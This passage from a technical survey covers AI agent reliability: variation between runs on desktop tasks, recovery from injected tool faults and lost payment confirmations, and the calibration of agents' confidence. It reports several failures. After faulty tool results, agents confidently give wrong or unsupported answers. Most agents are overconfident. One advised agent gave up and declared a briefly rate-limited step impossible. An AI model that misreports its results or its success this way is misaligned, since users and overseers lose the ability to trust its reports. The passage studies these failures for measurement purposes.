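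Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues studied why results vary. They used 361 tasks from OSWorld, in which an agent operates a desktop computer to do tasks such as editing documents and changing settings. One strong agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten.

The researchers then changed one possible cause at a time and ran each task three times in each setting. They applied McNemar's test to the tasks that passed all three runs, as described earlier. They also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks tasks by how much their number of successes changed and checks whether the rises outweigh the falls. Unlike McNemar's test, it can detect an improvement from one success to two.

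In the experiment on random decoding, the researchers set the temperature of three small models to 0 and ran them on software whose calculations don't depend on batch size. Pass^3 fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5. All three changes were statistically significant. For a fully repeatable agent, pass^3 would equal pass@1, but pass@1 was still 8 to 13 points higher. The remaining variation presumably came from the desktop, where, for example, a window may open slightly later in one run than in another.

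The other experiments used larger models. The table gives pass^3 in each setting.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Original tasks, altered desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Retries, told only that the attempt failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
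| Clarified, with a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| Clarified, with a revised plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

In the altered-desktop setting, two of the three runs had a different cursor size, dock position, icon theme and time zone, and one of them also had a different wallpaper. None of these changes affected the tasks, but Claude's drop was significant.

Ambiguous instructions had a clearer effect. One task asks the agent to "Make Times New Roman the default Font". GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, but the grader checked the default for all documents. To remove such ambiguities, the researchers had a language model rewrite every instruction using the grader's script, then corrected 25 rewrites by hand because they had made the task impossible or trivial.

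The rewrites raised pass^3 for all three models, but some did more than remove ambiguity. One task asked for five addresses while its grader accepted exactly three, and the rewrite fixed this grading error by asking for three. Another rewrite made its task easier by supplying the web address of a researcher's profile. The gains are therefore an upper limit on the effect of ambiguity.

Higher accuracy also accounted for some of the gain. The chance that two more runs succeed after one success (pass^3 divided by pass@1) rose from 79% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 92% for Claude, but barely changed for Kimi (70% and 69%).

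In the retry settings, a run could include up to five more attempts after a failure. Telling the agent what was wrong helped much more than telling it only that it had failed. The simulated user could give this feedback because it had access to the grader's results, whereas a real user would have to notice the failure and know its cause.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested the effect of changing plans. They compared successful and failed runs of each clarified task, gave the agent a plan based on what had worked, and revised the plan after another round. GPT-5 improved in both rounds, Kimi improved overall, and Claude got worse and then mostly recovered. The researchers conclude that variation in plans is a key cause of unreliability.

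Their evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the plans contained information about which actions pass, which would help even an agent that always followed the same plan. In a cleaner test, the small models at temperature 0 reused a plan written from only the instruction and the first screenshot. Compared with temperature 0 alone, pass^3 was better for Qwen3-VL-8B (21.9%), about the same for OpenCUA (18.8%) and worse for UI-TARS-1.5 (16.9%). So fixing the plan didn't reliably help unless the plan was also good.

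### Whether a varied path matters

Many tasks have several correct routes, and an agent that can take any of them may cope better when one is blocked. A brainstorming tool is useless if it produces the same ideas every time. Variation between runs is therefore not always a fault, and the results of *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* partly support this. Across four models, agreement between runs on the second action was at best slightly better than chance at predicting whether the agent's most common answer was correct. Its AUROC, the chance that a correctly answered task shows more agreement than a wrongly answered one, was between 0.49 and 0.60, compared with 0.62 to 0.78 for agreement on the final answer.

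Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied paths can be desirable, and say users can leave path consistency out of the score for open-ended work. This is reasonable, and leaving it out would hardly change their τ-bench results, because path consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall reliability score and varies little between the 13 agents. It changes the gap between any two agents' overall scores by less than 0.01.

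Path scores also count harmless and harmful changes equally, which is a weakness for work that does need an audit. If the airline's agent harmlessly reads the policy before the booking, its order score against run 1 drops to 0.5. The score is the same if it issues the refund before reading the policy. An auditor would do better to write down the rules that matter, such as checking identity before any refund, and count the runs that break them. Rabanser and colleagues do something similar in their separate safety measures, where a language model checks each run against a list of constraints.

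## Recovery after faults and interruptions

An agent recovers from a disturbance if it still reaches the correct end state after something goes wrong during the run. Undisturbed runs don't test this, so researchers deliberately cause an error at a controlled point in a run, a method called fault injection. Most of these experiments involve broken tools, and there is little evidence about agents that stop midway or users who change their minds.

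### Types of disturbance

Tool errors differ in whether the agent can see them. An explicit error returns a message, such as "connection timed out", while a silent error returns a normal-looking but wrong result, such as last week's fare. Errors also differ in how long they last. A transient error clears on its own, a permanent one recurs until somebody repairs the tool, and an intermittent one comes and goes.

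The right response to an explicit error depends on its cause. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) classifies errors by the correct next action. After a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the call if repeating it is safe. If the error names an invalid argument, the agent should correct it and call again. If the server refuses permission, the agent should stop and tell the user. A silent error gives no such cue, so the agent has to compare the result with something else it knows, such as the date on the record.

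Some disturbances don't involve a tool. The agent's process may stop midway, for instance when a server restarts, and resume with only part of its memory. The user may also interrupt. A customer who asked for a refund may decide halfway through to change her flight instead, and the agent then has to work out which of its completed steps still apply. The model itself can also develop a fault. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the stored weights of three models. When the flipped bits led to a malformed tool call, agents still completed the task in 3% to 26% of runs, depending on the model.

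### Measuring recovery

To recover, an agent has to detect the problem, change its plan if necessary, reach the correct end state, and avoid repeating actions that have already taken effect. Measuring these stages separately is useful because failures at different stages need different fixes. An agent that never detects a wrong fare needs better checks on its data, while one that detects a problem but keeps making the same failing call needs another way to reach the goal.

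The simplest measure of the end result is accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them. An agent that scores 80% without faults and 64% with them has a ratio of 0.8. This measure doesn't require repeated runs, but it includes tasks the agent can barely do, where a pass is mostly luck.

The recovery rate is the share of tasks the agent solved undisturbed that it solves again when a fault is introduced. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks undisturbed and solves 80. The experimenter runs those 80 twice more, once undisturbed and once with a fault. The agent solves 72 in the undisturbed run and 56 in the run with the fault, so its recovery rate is 56/80 = 70%. But seed variance caused it to fail 8 of the 80 even without a fault, so the fault doesn't account for the whole drop. Compared with the undisturbed rerun, the agent retained 56/72 = 78% of its normal performance.

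The same correction can be written in terms of probabilities. Let p be a task's success probability undisturbed and f its success probability with the fault. On average over many experiments,

recovery rate = average of (p × f) / average of p

retained share = average of (p × f) / average of p².

If the fault is harmless, f equals p and the retained share is 100%. The recovery rate is then pass^2 divided by pass@1, which is below 100% for any agent whose results vary. Agent B, with p = 0.6 on every task, would have a recovery rate of 60% after a harmless fault.

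Both figures need many tasks to be precise. In the example with 80 tasks, treating the two repeats as independent gives a 95% interval of about 66% to 91% for the retained share. This is enough to show that the fault did damage, but the interval is too wide to show how much.

A fault attached to a tool call has no effect if the agent never makes that call. Including runs where this happens makes faults look milder. Excluding them can also distort the comparison with undisturbed runs, because the remaining runs are those in which the agent chose the affected tool. A fairer comparison would also limit the undisturbed runs to those that reach the same call.

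### Errors that agents don't notice

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured the stages separately on 24 tasks from an established tool-use benchmark, covering areas such as share trading, travel booking and file management. Six models attempted each task without faults and with four kinds of fault, for 1,920 runs in all. Three kinds were explicit: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth replaced a correct result with a plausible wrong one, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

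A language model then read the agent's response to the affected call, without being told whether a fault had occurred, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan measured recovery by comparing the final state of each disturbed run with that of an undisturbed run by the same model. He also compared pairs of undisturbed runs to correct for seed variance. The last column of the table shows each rate of agreement divided by the rate for undisturbed pairs.

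| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched an undisturbed run | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 100% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 94% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 94% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 63% |
| Plausible wrong result | 58.8% | 60.4% | 95% |

Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Although 40% of runs with a timeout failed, comparing them with their undisturbed pairs showed no clear effect from the timeout. Kraishan attributes the missing tool's effect to the loss of a capability that no retry can restore. But he also writes that calls after the fault behaved normally, so it isn't clear whether the missing tool came back.

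Agents noticed the wrong results much less often than the explicit errors, yet their final states were almost unaffected. The fault changed what the agent read, not the underlying data, so an agent could leave an account in the correct state and still tell the owner the wrong balance. A measure based only on the final state misses this harm. It also checks whether runs agree rather than whether they are correct, so two runs that end in the same wrong state count as a match.

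Agents recovered from faults about equally often whether or not they noticed a problem. The final state matched in 55.6% of the faulted runs in which they did and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. Among runs with the same type of fault, recovery was modestly more common when the agent noticed a problem, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also accounted for the model.

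After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of runs, depending on the fault. They made three identical calls in fewer than 2% of runs, so in most cases they were trying different arguments rather than simply looping.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) checks agents' answers, which reveals harm that a final-state measure can miss. Its test environment, RetryRealistic, uses real files and databases and a local web server. Four agents attempted 30 tasks with nine types of fault, for 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, they gave the right answer in 19% to 68% of runs and confidently stated a wrong or unsupported one in 6% to 26%. In the remaining runs, they reported that they couldn't get the answer or gave none. The 19% to 68% figures are success rates with a fault present, not retained shares, so the range partly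 reflects differences in the agents' ordinary ability.

The type of fault strongly affected how agents failed. When a tool returned only part of the data, they gave a wrong answer in 38% of runs. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750, because it had added up only the half of the rows it received. When the operating system refused access to a file, agents gave a wrong answer in 15% of runs and usually admitted failure. Kaynar and colleagues call the main problem "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts bad data at once and builds its answer on it. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

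The evidence on whether more reasoning helps is mixed. Kraishan tested three pairs of models, each with a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and an ordinary model from the same family. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They recovered no better. But when Kaynar and colleagues removed step-by-step reasoning from their agents, the rate of wrong answers rose by 8.3 points. The results don't necessarily conflict, since one experiment compared different models and the other compared the same agents with and without reasoning.

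Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, found the same weakness with 120 scenarios. In one, agents had to find India's current population, but the test replaced the tool's answer with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The response included the year, but three of the five agents presented the figure as current. The other two found a recent estimate of about 1.43 billion. The best agent, which used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, handled 76 of 80 scenarios involving explicit errors or security attacks, but only 29 of 40 involving stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. To pass, an agent only had to respond safely, for example by reporting that a tool had timed out, so these scores don't measure how often it completed the task.

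### Why estimates of the damage differ

Rabanser and colleagues also injected tool faults at a rate of 20% and found that agents kept nearly all of their accuracy. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) found that the average task score fell by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

The most likely explanation is how long the faults lasted, since the same fault rate does much more harm when retrying doesn't help. Suppose each tool call fails one time in five, independently of the others. An agent that needs ten successful calls will meet at least one fault in 89% of runs, but if it can retry each call twice, it will complete all ten in 92%. If a failed call keeps failing however often it is retried, only 11% of runs will complete all ten without finding another route.

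Iannillo and colleagues tested agents mostly with permanent faults. Their software, MCP-Injector, sits between an agent and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard. They based the mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads about public tools on GitHub, where developers report and fix bugs. About 91% of the faults in this mix were permanent and less than 1% were transient. People seldom report an error that disappears on the second attempt, so the mix probably overstates how often permanent faults occur. For this reason, the researchers call it a stress test. Of the 1,905 faults that took effect, only 9 were transient or intermittent, too few to show how agents cope with them.

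Scoring also contributes to the gap. In the MCP-Injector experiment, a language model graded the quality of each answer. Even an ideal agent would have lost points, because correctly reporting a broken tool does not complete the task. Between 88% and 97% of the faulted runs finished, depending on the model and scaffold, but many gave a poor answer. The loss in score was 97% on a task that needed live data about game trends and only 19% on a unit-conversion task, which a model can often do without tools.

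Kraishan's results fit this explanation, since agents kept 94% of their performance after a single timeout. But a permanent fault is most damaging when the broken tool has no substitute. Kaynar and colleagues designed every task with an alternative way to get the answer, and their agents answered correctly in 60% of runs with a timeout that cleared on half of retries and in 59% of runs with a permanently missing file.

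Iannillo and colleagues tested two open-weight OpenAI models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and found no clear difference in the share of the score they retained, though the uncertainty was wide enough to allow a modest advantage for either. Scaffolds seemed to differ more, but the one that made the most tool calls also met the most faults, so the experiment can't show whether a scaffold did better because it handled faults well or because it met fewer of them.

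### Whether retries, advice and checks help

Retries work when the fault is both visible and temporary. Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to their weakest agent, which used Llama 3.3 70B, and it then handled all 10 timeout scenarios correctly, up from 3. It handled only 3 or 4 of the 10 stale-data scenarios correctly under every remedy they tried, because stale data looks like a successful result and doesn't trigger a retry.

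In this experiment, retrying also worked after a refused permission, because AgentCheck changes one tool response and lets later calls reach the working tool. A real server would normally refuse again.

Matching the response to the fault can avoid wasted attempts. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes software that identifies the likely type of failure and chooses a remedy, such as a retry, a corrected argument or fresh data. With one recovery attempt, the software completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for a plain retry and 88.2% for making a new plan. The main benchmark used predictable tools and predefined types of failure, so it doesn't show how well the software would diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

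Advice to the agent is less dependable. Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, tested agents on a private installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. The agents had to read files, create an issue, write a report and verify the result. If an agent tried to finish too early, it received either a list of unfinished steps with recovery advice or a neutral invitation to take one more turn. Both messages offered another turn so that the comparison would isolate the effect of the advice.

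With GPT-4o mini, advice reduced full success by 8.3 points. The difference was 0.0 points for GPT-4.1 mini and +1.1 for GPT-4.1, but missing results made both inconclusive. GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral message but failed with the advice in 20 cases. All involved a rate limit that would have cleared within five seconds, but the advised agent made no further tool calls and reported that it couldn't finish. The advice included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked. That may have caused the early stops, but Gupta couldn't isolate its effect from the rest of the wording.

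GPT-4o mini did better with a revised message that added information about which operations had run. It reached the correct final state in 82 of 96 runs with the revised message and 72 of 96 with the neutral one. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the correct state in 84 of 96 runs with either message. Recovery was impossible in the other 12, so the revised message could not have improved its result.

The placement of advice can matter as well as its content. Woo and colleagues kept the failed call in the conversation and added a note about the error in a new user message. On the ToolMaze benchmark, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The same method made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. This isn't surprising, because the temporary explicit faults in those tasks did little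 damage and the silent ones would not have triggered a note.

Silent errors need a check on the data itself. Kraishan told one pair of models to check every tool result, but they noticed no more faults than before. Kaynar and colleagues used separate software and a second, stronger model for the checks. The software checked whether the main values in an answer appeared in the tool results or could be calculated from them, and the second model could send the agent back to try again. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and wrong or unsupported answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. A total based on only half of the rows could still pass, because the software would recalculate it from the same half.

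### When the confirmation is lost

A retry can do serious damage if the first attempt has already changed something. Suppose an agent charges a customer $1,200 to renew a subscription. The payment service takes the money, but the connection drops before its confirmation arrives. The agent sees a timeout, as it would if the payment had never started, so better reasoning about the error message can't reveal whether the customer was charged. If the agent retries, the customer may pay twice, and if it gives up, the subscription may never be renewed.

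Software engineers have several protections against this problem.

An idempotency key is a unique label that the agent's software attaches to a request. The server stores the label with the result. If a second request arrives with the same label, the server returns the stored result instead of charging the customer again. This works only if the server supports such keys and the retry uses the same one. Software can calculate the key from the task, the tool and the arguments, so that it is the same after a restart. But if an agent rewords the payment description on its second attempt, the key changes and the server treats the retry as a new payment. If the customer wants two identical purchases, both may get the same key, and the server won't process the second.

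The agent can also avoid duplicates by checking whether the payment exists and resending it only if it doesn't. This needs a tool that shows the current state, and the agent might still pay twice if a slow payment appears just after the check.

A checkpoint is a saved record of progress from which an interrupted agent can resume. Restoring it doesn't reverse actions the agent has already taken, such as making a payment. If the software saves its progress only after a payment, a crash between the two makes the resumed agent pay again. If it records the payment as made beforehand, a crash may mean that the payment never happens. It is safer to save the intended payment and its idempotency key, which lets the payment service recognize a repeated request, then make the payment, and then save the result. If the resumed agent finds an intended payment without a result, it can check with the payment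 service or resend the request with the same key.

A compensating action offsets a change that the agent can't erase, as a refund offsets a duplicate charge. It may not restore everything, since the customer may already have paid an overdraft fee, and an email can't be unsent. The compensating action can also fail halfway.

### Results from UndoBench

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when the confirmation of a completed action is lost, using 12 workflows that included payments, database changes and cloud deployments. Each trial paired an undisturbed run with one that had the same settings and seed but lost the confirmation. The grader checked the final state and a log of every change, so a run in which the agent paid twice failed even if its closing message was correct.

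Their main measure, the conditional recovery success rate, is the recovery rate defined earlier. The main study used two small Llama models and 2,880 pairs of undisturbed and faulted runs. The undisturbed run succeeded in 2,406 pairs, or 83.5%, and the faulted run succeeded in 1,124 of those, for a recovery rate of 46.7%.

The study did not repeat the undisturbed runs, so this figure includes some seed variance, though probably not much. In the 474 pairs where the undisturbed run failed, the faulted run always failed too. If chance had a large effect, some of those faulted runs should have succeeded.

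Whether a retry did damage depended mainly on the service that received it. In five workflows, the service had no protection against duplicates, and automatic retries created a duplicate every time. Idempotency keys raised the average recovery rate from 42.8% to 53.5%, but only three of the 12 workflows used services that recognised the keys. In those three, faulted runs always recovered without duplicates if their partner runs had succeeded. With only 12 workflows, the 95% interval for the average gain ran from 0 to 24 percentage points.

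A private log of the agent's actions gave a recovery rate of 43.9%, little better than automatic retries. The log showed that the agent had sent a request, but the agent could not find out whether the service had carried it out.

Newer models were no safer. With automatic retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 succeeded in 81% and 77% of undisturbed runs, but their recovery rates were 21% and 22%. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise idempotency keys, the two models' combined recovery rate rose to 97% and duplicates disappeared. The agents hadn't changed, so nearly all of the earlier loss came from how their tools handled repeated requests. Seed variance therefore accounted for at most about 3% of these models' runs.

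The researchers then moved the fault to different points in the action. The table gives recovery rates for the two newer models on the four workflows that allowed all three versions.

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Confirmation lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Idempotency keys, where supported | 77% | 0% | 46% |
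| Private log | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If nothing has changed yet, a retry is safe and the elaborate methods add no benefit. If a change has already been completed, checking before retrying restores the recovery rate to almost the same level. Sah and colleagues added this method after planning the main study, so a new experiment needs to confirm its advantage.

Faults during a change are the hardest to repair because they leave the work half done. Checking the current state helped only in the cloud workflow, where the agent could see that the new version of a service already existed and only had to redirect traffic to it. In a Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked the next attempt. In a storage workflow, the check didn't detect a partial upload, so the agent uploaded the data again. To recover, an agent must be able to detect what the fault left behind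 and have a permitted way to repair it.

UndoBench has no comparable results for checkpoints or compensating actions. It excludes checkpoints because an agent can't save and restore the state of an outside payment service, and compensating actions because the agents had no predefined ways to reverse their changes. The case for both methods therefore rests on their use in ordinary software.

### Agents that stop midway and users who change their minds

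UndoBench's list of faults includes a crash after the agent receives a confirmation but before it saves a checkpoint. Sah and colleagues didn't test this fault because their software couldn't reproduce it faithfully. Results from tool faults are a poor guide to how an agent would recover from such a crash. After a timeout, an agent still has its record of the conversation, including what it was trying to do. After a crash, it may have only the last checkpoint, which won't include a payment made since then.

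Losing context can cause a milder version of the same problem without a crash. If a scaffold replaces old messages with a summary and the summary omits an email the agent sent, the agent may send it again. A test of tool errors won't detect this unless the run is long enough for the scaffold to summarize the conversation.

A good experiment would interrupt the agent at several points in each task, particularly between an action and the next checkpoint. It would then resume the agent from its last checkpoint and compare the final state with that of an uninterrupted run. It should count duplicate and missing actions separately, because an agent that pays twice and one that skips a payment need opposite corrections.

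The experiments in this section also left out users who interrupt, so they don't provide a retained share for interruptions. Measuring that share would require a different comparison, because an interruption can change the correct result. If a customer asks for a refund and then asks for a new flight instead, the natural control is a run in which she asks for the new flight from the start. The experimenter would check whether both runs end with the right booking and no leftover refund.

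Results would have to report when the interruption occurred. Before the agent has acted, a changed request only requires a new plan. After it has issued a refund, for example, it may need to take a compensating action, and some changes may no longer be possible. If the user tells the agent to stop, it should take no further action and accurately report what it has already done, but ordinary accuracy scoring would count that run as a failure.

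## Whether an agent's confidence matches its success

An agent's confidence in a run is an estimate of the probability that the run succeeds. If the estimates are good, a user can accept high-confidence runs and check the rest. Any agent can give an estimate on request, but in most experiments it is too high. On long coding tasks, it often distinguishes successful runs from failed ones only slightly better than chance.

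### Ways to obtain a confidence score

| Method | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before the run | One request, sometimes with a look through the files | Nobody knows yet how this run will go |
| Ask during the run | One request at each checkpoint | Confidence may follow the length of the run, not its quality |
| Ask after the run | One request, or a separate review | The money is already spent, and the agent may repeat the misunderstanding that caused its error |
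| Read the model's token probabilities | Almost none | Many companies don't release them, and they measure certainty about words |
| Train a separate predictor | Many finished runs with known outcomes | A new model needs a new predictor |
| Compare repeated runs | The full price of every extra run | An agent that always makes the same mistake agrees with itself |

After each run, Rabanser and colleagues gave the agent its full record and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, with hints such as whether it had met any errors. This is among the methods that need the least compute. They call it the only method available to people who use leading models through standard interfaces, but asking for a rating before the run and repeating the run need no special access either.

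An agent's token probabilities can be a misleading guide to whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on recorded runs from two text games and a simulated online shop. At first, the uncertainty in the model's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did. Training the model to state its confidence more accurately also made it much more certain in its choice of tokens, and in two of the three environments, greater certainty was then associated with failure.

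A separate predictor can use the whole run to estimate whether the agent succeeded. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a simple model on features such as how the agent's certainty changes from step to step, and notes that each labelled run is expensive to produce. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) also uses coding agents' internal states, which requires access to the model. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) tested a predictor of this kind on nine open-weight models, using single answers to five multiple-choice tests rather than long runs. The predictor ranked likely errors better than the probability of the chosen answer did in 41 of 45 comparisons.

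Agreement between runs predicts success well on short questions. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, tried to predict which maths questions a small model could solve. On a scale where 1 is perfect, untrained methods that looked only at the question scored at most 0.57, while agreement among five answers scored 0.78. A version of the model trained to judge the question before answering scored 0.80 and used only about 151 tokens per question. Running an agent five times costs five times as much as running it once, and may also repeat actions such as issuing a refund.

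### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and results. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the runs to which it gives a confidence of 0.8 succeed. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), an experimenter sorts the runs into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of runs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (runs in bin / all runs) × |success rate in bin − mean confidence in bin|.

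The Brier score needs no bins. With c for a run's confidence and y for its outcome (1 or 0), it is

Brier score = the average of (c − y)² over all runs,

so lower is better. AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks successes above failures. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

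Suppose an agent makes ten runs:

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0225 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The agent's mean confidence is 0.62 and its accuracy is 0.60. The squared errors add up to 1.665, so the Brier score is 0.167. The failure at 0.80 contributes more than a third of the total, because squaring penalises confident mistakes heavily.

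Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The successes at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 rank above all four failures, those at 0.70 and 0.60 rank above three each, and the one at 0.40 ranks above two. That gives 20 correctly ordered pairs, so the AUROC is 20/24 = 0.833.

The ECE depends on how the runs are binned. With the five highest confidences in one bin and the five lowest in another, the gaps are 0.04 and 0, and the ECE is 0.02. With ten bins of width 0.1, most bins contain one run and the ECE is 0.31. A single run either succeeds or fails, so its bin has a gap even if the forecast was the best possible. ECE figures from few runs therefore tend to be too high.

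Now suppose the agent had answered 0.60 every time.

| | The ten confidences above | Always 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between mean confidence and accuracy | 0.02 | 0 |
| ECE (two bins for the ten confidences) | 0.02 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.167 | 0.240 |
| AUROC | 0.833 | 0.5 |

The constant answer is perfectly calibrated on average and useless for choosing runs. A user who wanted to accept five of the ten would have to pick at random and could expect three successes, whereas the five most confident runs include four. **A low calibration error is no evidence that an agent can tell its good runs from its bad ones.**

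The opposite fault, good ranking with poor calibration, is easier to repair. Halving every confidence in the example would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.833, and a user who knew about the error could double the numbers. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, similarly found that when older models made predictions from tables of data, their probabilities were often consistently too high or too low, yet on many tasks the more extreme ones were also more accurate.

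### The limit that seed variance sets

If a run succeeds with probability p and the forecast is c, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The second term is zero when c equals p, so the best forecast is the true probability. The first term remains no matter how good the forecaster is, and its average over tasks is the within-task variance.

On a task with p = 0.6, the best forecast before any run is 0.6. This forecast is the same for runs that will succeed and runs that will fail, so it can't separate them. All of Agent B's tasks are like this, so it can't achieve a Brier score below 0.24 or an AUROC above 0.5 before its runs begin. Agent A's results never vary, so it could in principle achieve a Brier score of 0 and an AUROC of 1.

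Only evidence from the run itself can improve the confidence estimates on agent B's tasks. Suppose B tests its own work, and the tests pass in 90% of its successful runs and 30% of its failed ones. Its confidence should then rise to 0.82 if the tests pass and fall to 0.18 if they fail. These updates improve the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.15 and the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.80.

For many real agents, this limit is high. In the repeat study on professional tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 12 tasks every time, never passed 63, and passed the other 12 about 40% of the time. Someone who knew each task's pass rate could have ranked the runs with an AUROC of about 0.98 before they started. The true limit is a little lower, because the rates are estimated from only five runs. Agents' own forecasts usually score far below it, so most of their errors probably come from misjudging tasks rather than from chance.

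Hathidara measured the two abilities separately in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The agent attempted each task several times and stated at every step how likely it was to succeed. Over the first three steps, the untrained agent's confidence ranked tasks well, with an AUROC of 0.825. It was worse at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task, with an AUROC of 0.606. Four versions of training that rewarded accurate confidence raised the AUROC for ranking tasks to between 0.85 and 0.90, though only one of the gains was statistically significant. They produced no clear change in the AUROC for attempts at the same task. In TextWorld, the other game, a version of the training improved the ranking of attempts at the same task by 0.07 over the first three steps.

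The training also cut the ECE in ALFWorld from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but most of the drop came from the agents learning to report low confidence. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs. A constant forecast of 0.057 would have had a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

A fair test of an agent's confidence during a run compares successful and failed runs at the same step. Failed runs in ALFWorld last longer, so a late step is more likely to belong to a failure. Over whole runs, ranking steps only by how early they came predicted success at least as well as the trained agents' confidence did.

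### The Princeton findings

Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models, especially Claude models, were clearly better calibrated than earlier ones, which often gave high confidence to runs that had failed. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only consistently underconfident model.

Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The researchers suggest that τ-bench gives an agent more evidence of whether it has succeeded, since its actions are more structured and the simulated customer's replies may reveal whether the problem is solved. A GAIA agent that finds a plausible wrong answer on the web gets no such feedback.

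The improvement on τ-bench is modest. According to the paper's plot captions, all agents were severely overconfident there, and confidence didn't help predict success for any agent except Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. The results from the 26 airline tasks are also imprecise, because an accurate agent fails only a few of them.

Based on the scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, 12 of the 15 agents had worse Brier scores than if they had always reported their average accuracy as their confidence. For an agent with accuracy m, that constant forecast has a Brier score of m(1 − m). The most accurate agent succeeded in 80.0% of runs, but its Brier score was 0.19, worse than the constant forecast's 0.16, and its AUROC was only 0.54. The agent with the best AUROC, 0.75, had an accuracy of 74.6% and a Brier score of 0.16, better than its constant forecast's 0.19. For most of these agents,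 a user who already knew the average accuracy on similar tasks would have had a better forecast from that number than from the agent's stated confidence.

Wrong answer keys make agents look overconfident. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time and gives 0.8 as its confidence, but the answer key is wrong on one task in ten and marks correct work as a failure. Measured accuracy drops to 72%, and this perfectly calibrated agent appears overconfident by 8 points. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 airline tasks with those on the 26 verified ones. Of their reliability measures, predictability improved most on the verified tasks, mainly through better calibration. Some of that gain would occur even if the removed tasks had correct answer keys, because removing tasks that agents usually fail raises accuracy and so narrows the gap between an overconfident agent's confidence and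 its accuracy.

### Forecasts before, during and after coding tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared estimates of an agent's chance of success made before, during and after a run. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes 107 lines of code in four files on average. The estimates came from a second agent, built on the same model as the first, which could read files but not run code. It saw the task and the existing code before the run, the work so far during the run, and the finished change afterwards. In a final variant, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

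The table gives the mean confidence, with the AUROC in brackets.

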